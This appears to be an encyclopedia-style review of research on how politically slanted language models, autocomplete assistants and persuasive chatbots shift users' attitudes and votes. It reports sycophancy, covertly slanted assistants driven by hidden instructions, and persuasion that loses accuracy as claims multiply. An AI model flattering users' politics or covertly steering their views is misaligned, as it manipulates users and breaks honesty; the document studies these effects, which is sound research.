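# Effects of opinionated language models on users' political attitudes

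## Model opinions and how their effect on people is measured

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue or answer whatever a person types. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on language models. People use them to look things up, draft messages and essays, and sometimes think through political questions. A language model is *opinionated* if it produces one side of a disputed question more often than the other, whether by design or by accident. Its *lean* is the direction and strength of the political views that its output favours. Both terms describe only the output and don't imply that the model believes anything. Researchers have run experiments to find out whether writing or talking with an opinionated model changes people's political attitudes, and if so, by how much and for how long.

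### Where a lean comes from

A model's political lean comes partly from its training data. Companies train most models on text from the internet and choose what to include. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan says in Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) that this material tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, rich and democratic populations. Later training can add to the lean or reduce it. Companies pay workers to score answers, then adjust the model toward the answers that score well. Some also reward particular traits. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

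A model's opinions also depend on its system prompt, which is text that a company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which a minor change to the prompt made many models answer more neutrally. Finally, a company may want its model to lean politically. The social media site Gab advertises its model Arya as built on Christian and conservative principles, but Arya still gave more left-leaning than right-leaning arguments when Schaul tested it.

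People often confuse three situations that call for different evidence. A model has an *untold lean* if its training left it favouring one side without being instructed to. It has a *covert slant* if someone secretly instructs it to favour one side while it appears to be an ordinary assistant. In *overt persuasion*, someone instructs a chatbot to argue openly for a position or a candidate. Most experiments use a covert slant, as Maurice Jakesch and colleagues did in 2023 with a writing assistant, or overt persuasion, because an experimenter can include an instruction for one group and leave it out for another. Untold leans are harder to test because nobody has a copy of ChatGPT that is identical except for its lean. The experiments therefore mostly show what a deliberate slant can do. Whether everyday chatbots have the same effect depends on how far they lean.

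### How strongly deployed models lean

The starkest recent figures come from Schaul's June 2026 test for *The Washington Post*. He asked six models more than two dozen political questions, limited each answer to 30 words, and marked by hand whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) lists the results for each model, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies several of the model versions.

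| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Schorr counts Grok among the most balanced models. That is fair across the whole set of questions, because Grok's left-only answers outnumbered its right-only answers by just seven points. But 73% of its answers gave only one side, so a person who asks Grok one question will usually see only one view. Gemini is balanced within individual answers, almost all of which include both views.

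The companies objected to the test. OpenAI could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that Claude normally has more room to add context. Schaul asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable, so chance is not a good explanation for the findings. The 30-word limit is a more serious problem because it leaves little space for two positions. The test probably measures which side a model's output favours when there is only room for one.

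The laboratories' own tests give a milder picture. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each topic phrased in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A second model graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
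- covering one side only
- refusing without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. That estimate is a poor guide to bias in political conversations, because it is a share of all responses, few of which concern politics.

Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests, such as one to defend Republican healthcare policy and one to defend the Democratic policy, and a grader model checks whether both got help of similar depth and quality. Across 1,350 pairs in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models ran with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, so the conditions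 were not quite equal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 with no system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

These scores are compatible with Schaul's table, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one of them when a user asks a neutral question and wants a short reply. Results evidently depend a great deal on the type of task and on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on some 148,000 texts, from analyses to social media posts, that six models wrote about 107 Swedish political issues. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT produced mostly neutral texts, while Grok deviated clearly on migration, crime and gender.

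Results can vary even within a single test. The Political Compass is a questionnaire that places people on a left–right and an authoritarian–libertarian axis. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports results from 300 variants of it, run on eight smaller open models in 14 languages. Most models scored libertarian-left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format each changed the results considerably.

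The most common finding for deployed models is a left lean in American politics, which ranges from barely visible to strong depending on the model and the task. Experimenters who instruct a model to take a side intend it to favour that side almost every time the issue comes up, and only the most one-sided results in Schaul's table come close to that. However, experiments are usually short, while a person may use the same chatbot for years.

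### Answers that move with the user

A model's average lean does not reliably show what answers each user sees, because models do not give everyone the same answer. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "perspective sycophancy" for output that excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint, the kind that matters in politics.

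Sycophancy also complicates the measurements above. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave standard political questionnaires to six leading models and varied only the asker's claimed identity. The scores changed with that identity. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the left lean in such audits comes from models adapting their answers to the sort of person likely to run one.

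The most detailed evidence on wording is POLI-SHIFT, a set of test questions that Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, used on ten models, ten disputed topics and three countries (the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia). They started from neutral questions in national election surveys and then added political signals in three ways:

- They swapped contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", and kept the question otherwise the same.
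- They built in a premise, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy.
- They left the question alone and supplied a short biography of the user.

Answers moved toward the politics of the signal in every model. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to opposite wordings averaged 0.74 points for contested terms and 1.14 points for premises. Swapping terms flipped the side a model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for the seven open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna flipped in 20.9% of pairs in the multiple-choice format, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flipped in at most 0.9%. Biographies affected answers mainly when they stated the user's ideology. Answers to a self-described liberal and a self-described conservative differed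 by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models and by 0.61 and 0.68 points in the two closed models with enough usable answers. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects.

Some of this movement in models' answers is less troubling than it sounds. Contested terms rarely mean exactly the same thing, and a question that presupposes strained hospitals will naturally lead to an answer that discusses them. The biographies are a cleaner test because the question stays fixed, but few people start by telling a chatbot their ideology.

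Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) is a field audit that examines how the information ChatGPT has gathered about its users affects its answers. Just before the midterm elections, 160 Americans sent scripted questions through their own accounts, twice with the memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved toward the participant's own party by a small amount, 0.10 standard deviations, though this result is preliminary. All participants used the same wording, which removed the signal that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found so effective. People who phrase their own questions may well get answers that fit their politics more closely.

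A model with a fixed political lean should push all users in the same direction, while a sycophantic model should push each user further toward the side they already favor. If a study of sycophancy averages over users from both parties, their opposite shifts can cancel out.

### Measuring a shift in attitude

Researchers randomly assign people either to use the opinionated model or to join a control group, which may use a neutral model, chat about an unrelated topic or work without any model. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the experiment begins. Without it, comparing people who use a chatbot with people who do not would reveal little about the model's effect, because the two groups differ in age, education and many other ways.

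Take an invented experiment with 2,000 participants. Each rates support for a carbon tax from 0 to 100. Half of them then discuss the tax with a chatbot that has instructions to favour it, and the other half talk to the same chatbot about cooking. Afterwards everyone rates the tax again. Average support rises from 50 to 54 in the first group and from 50 to 51 in the control group, perhaps because some people simply answer differently the second time. The *attitude shift* is the difference between the two changes:

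(54 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 3 points

Whether 3 points is a lot depends on how widely opinions vary. If the answers have a standard deviation of 30, the *standardised effect* is

d = 3 / 30 = 0.1

If answers follow a bell curve, d = 0.1 would move the average person from the middle of the control group to about its 54th percentile. Converting shifts to d makes studies with different scales comparable. For example, a shift of 0.3 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 gives d = 0.2, twice the effect of the carbon tax chatbot. An average shift of 3 points can mean that everyone moved by 3 points or that only one person in ten moved, by 30 points. It differs from a 3-percentage-point rise in the share of people who support the tax, which is another common way to report a shift.

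Collecting a first round of answers mainly makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 people per group, a standard deviation of 30 points and only the final ratings, the standard error of the difference is 30 × √(2/1000), or about 1.3 points, so a 3-point shift is barely distinguishable from chance. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating cuts the error to about 0.8 points. The size of the measured effect also depends on the comparison group. Some studies compare people who used a left-slanted model with people who used a right-slanted one. If both slants work equally well, the difference between these groups is twice the shift that either would show against a neutral control.

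Random assignment does not remove *demand effects*, changes in answers that occur because participants guess what the researchers expect. Someone who rates a carbon tax, hears a chatbot praise it and then gets the same question again can easily guess the hypothesis and may change their answer to fit it. The control group gets no such hint, so the measured shift includes these changes. Studies of overt persuasion are the most vulnerable. Researchers can reduce these effects by burying the key question among unrelated ones, giving a cover story, or asking again later in what looks like a separate survey.

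Asking again later also shows whether the shift lasts. Minutes after a conversation, the chatbot's arguments are fresh and the participant has heard no reply to them. Over the following weeks people forget, talk to friends and see the news, and some drift back to their old view. After a month, the 3-point shift might have shrunk to 1 point. Both groups have to answer the follow-up, since opinion on the tax may have changed for everyone in the meantime. The researchers also have to check who has dropped out. If people drop out because the chatbot annoyed them, the groups no longer match and the shift will look larger than it is.

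## Writing with an assistant that favours one side

Many email programs and word processors now offer to finish a person's sentence. If the suggestions favour one side of an issue, that side becomes easier to write, which may influence the writer's views without any open attempt to persuade. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) calls this *latent persuasion* and compares it to a nudge, such as a default option on a form. Anyone can see the options on a form, but a model's bias may be hidden even from the company that built it.

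### The social media experiment

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants saw a mock-up of a Reddit discussion headed "Is social media good for society?" and had to write a reply of at least five sentences. A control group of 507 wrote alone, 508 people had an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that criticised it.

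The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. About 1.5 seconds after a participant stopped typing, a suggested continuation began to appear in grey, letter by letter. The participant could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one or carry on typing. To produce the slant, the researchers placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. The suggestions still tended to agree with participants who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers hid a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences that the model suggested took the intended side, compared with 62% when it was finishing a sentence that the participant had begun.

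The researchers then split the replies into 9,223 sentences, and 500 other people judged whether each sentence called social media good, bad, both or neither. In the control group, 28% of sentences called it good and 38% called it bad. People with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, which normally gives odds ratios. If they are odds ratios, the favourable assistant raised the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%, rather than to the 57% that multiplying 28% by 2.04 would give. Either way, the effect was large (d = 0.5).

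The change in the writing is unsurprising because the model wrote some of it, so the survey that followed is more informative. Among people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers the other way by d = 0.19. Attitudes moved less than half as far as the writing did. The control group had no assistant, but the mere presence of one can't explain the result, because the two slants moved people's opinions in opposite directions.

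Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant's side, and 30% of those who disagreed, disputed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". About a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought it had influenced their argument. Some participants probably noticed the slant without being counted, because anyone who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible had no good way to answer the "balanced and reasonable" question. Still, only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, so demand effects are less of a worry.

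The assistant in the experiment was much more slanted than most everyday assistants are likely to be. Jakesch and colleagues tested a single topic, chosen partly because few people hold entrenched views on it, so the result may not carry over to abortion or immigration. They asked about prior opinions only at the end, to avoid committing people to a position before they wrote. By then the treatment had affected how participants remembered those opinions, by 14% of a standard deviation, so every comparison between people who agreed and disagreed with the assistant relies on an imperfect measure. They did not check whether the shift in attitudes lasted, but thought it "likely transient" and no greater than the ordinary effect of advertising.

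### How writing could change the writer

Jakesch and colleagues considered three explanations:

- *Informational influence*: the suggestions contained facts or arguments that people hadn't thought of.
- *Normative influence*: people went along with the assistant as they might with a person whose approval they wanted.
- *Behavioural influence*: the suggestions changed what people did while writing, and their views followed.

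The behavioural explanation draws on self-perception theory, which holds that people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly by observing their own behaviour. Someone who has just written three sentences about how social media keeps families in touch may conclude that they approve of it.

The researchers doubted that new information could explain the whole effect. The slant appeared in participants' first sentence and stayed about as strong until the last, whereas good arguments should persuade people gradually.

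That evidence is largely inconclusive, because the assistant offered its first suggestion as soon as a participant paused, early enough for a new idea to reach the first sentence. The measure is also based on the text, some of which GPT-3 wrote. The researchers measured attitudes only once, at the end, so it is unknown whether they changed suddenly or gradually.

Social pressure is a less well-supported explanation. Most participants thought the assistant had expertise, including most of those who disagreed with it. But the interface presented it as a tool, and participants' comments did not suggest that they felt obliged to comply.

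Paid participants may also have pressed the tab key to accept suggestions and finish sooner. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistant moved the replies of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. Accepting text saves time, so heavy users of the assistant would tend to end up in the fast group even if they weren't rushing. But haste can't fully explain the effect, because the slower writers had ample time for five sentences and their replies still moved. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the model's words.

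In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied the writing process more closely by giving 19 people a similar slanted assistant, then interviewing them over a replay of their session. One recalled, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to focus on the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". People typically asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, and often they did, but this check can't reveal points the assistant never raised. Participants felt in control throughout because they could always delete or edit the text.

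Bhat and colleagues also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When participants saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, the odds that the topic appeared in their reply were 3.97 times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. Some of this association surely runs the other way, because the model continued what participants had started, so a person who opened with addiction would get suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues accept that their analysis is not strictly causal. The comparison between randomly assigned groups gives stronger evidence of an effect. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did.

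The informational and behavioural explanations are hard to separate on this evidence, because a suggestion brings an idea to mind and the writer then supports it with examples from their own life.

### Sharper political issues

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed several of the earlier limits in two experiments with 2,582 people, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

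In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about whether education should use standardised tests. The control group wrote alone, while a second group had a GPT-3.5 assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without an assistant. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion on testing, among questions on unrelated topics. On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side than the control group. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is only a guess, the effect would be d = 0.4, around twice the one found in 2023.

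The second experiment used GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant's slant was liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The researchers asked the 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so the comparison didn't rely on memory. People who used the assistant moved toward its side, while the control group did not. Awareness of the slant was again low, and roughly three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

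These results counter the objection that latent persuasion only works on a topic few people feel strongly about. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the results don't show how long the persuasion lasts.

Reading the fixed list of arguments changed people's attitudes less than writing with the assistant did, so the content of the arguments doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, attributed part of the influence to people working the biased viewpoints into their own writing. The published abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, is more cautious and concludes only that easier access to the biased information does not fully explain the effect. That caution seems right, because the assistant may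 have drawn more attention to the same arguments. A person can skim a list once and forget it, whereas suggestions keep appearing mid-sentence and fit what the person is writing.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had not designed the experiments to identify a mechanism, and named three candidates: self-perception, cognitive dissonance and biased scanning. In cognitive dissonance, people adjust their stated attitude to match what they have written because the mismatch is uncomfortable. In biased scanning, writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind. Dissonance theory predicts a larger shift when people feel free to refuse the task. When 39 laboratories tested this with 4,898 people, writing an essay against one's own view shifted attitudes more than writing a neutral essay did, but a greater sense of choice made no significant difference. This casts some doubt on the dissonance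 explanation, but supports the broader idea that writing can change the writer's attitudes.

Most of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators, but a separate team has found something similar. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, had 672 people assess two applicants for a financial analyst job, "Jennifer" and "John", while receiving autocomplete suggestions. When the suggestions described Jennifer with stereotypically male traits such as "analytical", participants rated her as more competent and offered her a higher salary, but were less willing to work with her. The method of influence is the same as in the other studies, though people presumably change their judgement of an invented applicant more easily than a political attitude.

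### Writers who accepted nothing

In the first *Science Advances* experiment, roughly 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its text, but Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. This is a problem for the simplest behavioural account, in which people put the model's words in their essay and then come to believe them. Williams-Ceci suggested that just seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes.

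Comparing people who refused every suggestion with the control group can mislead, because participants decided for themselves whether to accept any. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2019) explain in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* that selecting a subgroup by something that happened after the experiment began can bias the result by any amount, in either direction. Suppose the control group's average support for standardised tests is 3.0. If the people who refused every suggestion are mostly sceptics who would otherwise have averaged 2.5, a real shift of half a point towards support would look like no shift at all. If they are mostly supporters who would have averaged 3.5, they would seem to have shifted by half a point even if their views hadn't changed. The control group contains the same sorts of people, but nobody can tell which of them would have refused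 every suggestion.

In the 2023 data, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so sceptics may be more likely to refuse its help. If so, the comparison would understate the shift. Collecting opinions beforehand, as in the second experiment, helps because researchers can measure how much each person changed. Even so, people who refuse help may also differ in how readily they change their minds. Averaging across everyone who had the assistant, including those who refused its help, avoids the problem entirely, and this average also shifted.

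Suggestions may also influence writers who accept none of them. In the logs that Bhat and colleagues analysed, people seemed to take up the assistant's topics in their own words, and one interviewee described rejecting a suggestion and then writing a personal version of it. Such a person could still come to believe what they wrote. Others argued against the suggestion, which might strengthen their original view. A cleaner test would randomly disable the accept key for some writers, so that they saw the same suggestions but could not insert them.

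### Why warnings did not help

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in attitudes. Telling people about the bias should have protected them if they shifted because they hadn't noticed it, and the researchers expected it to, partly because similar measures had worked against misinformation. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, an author of both the 2023 and 2026 studies, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The experiment spread 1,097 people over several conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

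In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 669 British writers to compose a political paragraph and then edit an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion. Some first had to acknowledge a notice, for example that AI tends to make a person's political opinion seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own. Without any notice, they edited it 23.1% of the time and preferred it 57.8% of the time. The researchers did not measure whether the writers' attitudes changed, so the study shows only that the notices did not reliably make people more guarded about the text.

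The interviews suggest a reason. Warned writers will presumably look harder for false or extreme suggestions, but a slanted assistant can influence them with reasonable points that all favour one side. They would have to think of the missing points unaided while new suggestions keep interrupting. Warnings may work better in open conversation, since perceived bias makes a chatbot less persuasive, according to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning for writers would have to appear alongside each biased suggestion. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before turning to AI for help.

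## Talking with a chatbot that takes a side

A chatbot has more opportunity to influence people than autocomplete does, because it can explain an issue from scratch and answer objections. But users can see that a chatbot's answers are not their own words, which may make them easier to reject than a phrase that autocomplete suggests in the middle of an essay they are writing.

### Leans that nobody asked for

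In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how language models affect voters when the models lean politically without being told to. All 18 models they tested preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump in a simulated election. The researchers then had 935 registered American voters chat with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 for five exchanges, without instructing the models to persuade anyone. About 20% of the Trump supporters reduced their support for him afterwards. That figure only compares their support before and after the chat, and all three models are long out of date.

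Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, ran a better-controlled test. They first gave models the questions from a large survey of American voters. Every model leaned Democratic overall, but some leaned left on some topics and right on others. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare and immigration and strongly conservative ones on policing. The researchers therefore picked the models that leaned furthest left and furthest right on each topic in the experiment.

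The 1,523 participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, they were randomly assigned either to give their opinion straight away or to discuss the proposal with a model for three minutes first. Some models had a covert slant, meaning a hidden instruction to argue for one side. Others were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. A further group of participants talked to a model that presented both sides.

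People ended up on the model's side 60% of the time when it was instructed to argue and 50% of the time when it wasn't. After statistical adjustment, the instruction raised that share by 10.6 percentage points. Models left to behave naturally had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The instructed models account for the average effect of 3.5 points across all the one-sided models.

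This is the most direct evidence on everyday chatbots, and it is reassuring up to a point. The data are still compatible with an effect of up to about 1.5 percentage points, judging by how the paper's other results convert from odds ratios. The "conservative" models were only the most conservative ones available, and many may have produced little slanted text. Aldahoul and colleagues put political questions from real ChatGPT conversations to five newer models, and a panel of grader models rated between 64% and 80% of each model's answers neutral. The most likely explanation for the null result is that a lean which shows up in forced-choice surveys mostly disappears in a short, open conversation.

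### Secretly slanted chatbots

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a much stronger slant. They gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot running on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, with hidden text that made it liberal, conservative or neutral.

In the first task, participants gave their opinion on two obscure topics, asked the chatbot about them, and gave their opinion again. One topic, such as covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage), usually appeals to conservatives. The other, such as multifamily housing, usually appeals to liberals. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine, and in 80.7% of first messages they just asked what the topic was.

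Participants moved towards the chatbot's side even when it wasn't their own. On the conservative topics, the odds of a larger conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative chatbot as for Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot moved in the liberal direction. On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties, but the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral chatbot itself moved both parties to the left, which shows that a neutral comparison is hard to build.

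In the second task, participants acted as a city mayor, divided leftover funds among four services, and got the chatbot's comments before settling on a final budget. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and gave 5.5 points more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points, and gave 5.0 more to education and 3.4 more to welfare. The slanted chatbots used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as safety or fairness.

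Few people have convictions about the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law that was one of the liberal topics, and there is no party line on how a fictional city should spend its spare cash. These results therefore don't show that partisans give up their convictions this easily. Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so some of the movement came from people taking advice they had requested. Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

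About 54% of the people who talked with a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that they were less influenced by it. But the groups of those who noticed and those who didn't were small and not randomly assigned, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about what a warning would do.

### Chatbots under orders to persuade

The largest body of evidence concerns chatbots instructed to persuade people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

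The researchers varied several things that might make a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Extra attitude shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply for predicted persuasiveness, open-source models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Asking the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 |
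| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than many people had feared. The two versions of GPT-4o were about equally large and differed in their later training, yet the difference in persuasiveness between them exceeded the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a second model on past conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

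Personalisation made little difference to persuasion, even when the model knew the person's age, party and reasons for their view. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas in the British experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The British experiments had far more participants, so their estimate probably deserves more weight.

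The best predictor of persuasion was *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims the chatbot made in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude shift. Asking the model for facts worked better than asking it to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. But how well a prompt works evidently depends on the model. In Chen, Kalla and Le's benchmark of frontier models (March 2026), the same kind of instruction made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive.

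Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate, but for the March 2025 GPT-4o the share was 62% when it was prompted to use facts and 78% with other prompts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it produced more falsehoods without becoming more persuasive, which suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. With every setting chosen to maximize persuasion, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

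The researchers contacted some participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained.

### Votes

A vote for president may be harder to change than an opinion on a policy. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 people talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. The most widely quoted result is a shift of 3.9 points on a 0–100 scale of candidate preference, which is how far the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters, according to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the general effect at around 2 to 3 points. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

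Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points. In Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was also at least 10 points. Americans had presumably already heard most of what could be said about Trump, but much less about psychedelics.

Some people changed their voting intentions too. In the United States, the share planning to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a pro-Harris conversation, and the share planning to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share planning to vote for him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers instructed it to avoid facts and evidence. The smaller effect without facts and evidence fits the British findings on information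 density.

Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They had also agreed to take part, whereas voters outside a study can close the chat.

The studies differ on whose views change most. The American chatbots had more effect on people who opposed the chatbot's candidate than on people who already supported that candidate, but Aldahoul and colleagues found that participants moved less when a model argued against their own party. The type of question may explain some of this difference. An opponent who moves from 10 to 25 on a 0–100 scale would still answer "oppose" in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, where the only options were support and oppose.

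### Why AI out-argues people

If chatbots persuade through facts, they should have an advantage over people, who can't recall and type facts as quickly. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this by having British adults discuss a policy in writing with either an AI or a person, without telling them which.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. They shifted attitudes by 8.3 points compared with a control conversation, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote more and used more facts, but the AI still shifted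 attitudes by 4.1 points more than they did.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (margin of error about ±1.7) when the researchers held it to roughly human speed and length. Before that, the AI had produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half to write them. With the limits in place, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were dropped by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was.

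The researchers conclude that the quantity of information explains much of the AI's advantage. They are probably right, but the limits changed speed, length and factual content together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making only four or five per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. That result fits the researchers' explanation less neatly. Skilled people seem to persuade more with each claim, and the AI makes up for this by making more of them.

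People can learn one-sided facts from a chatbot whether or not they know someone has told it to supply them. A covert slant could therefore work in much the same way as open argument. Hidden instructions had a 10.6-point effect in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that it does.

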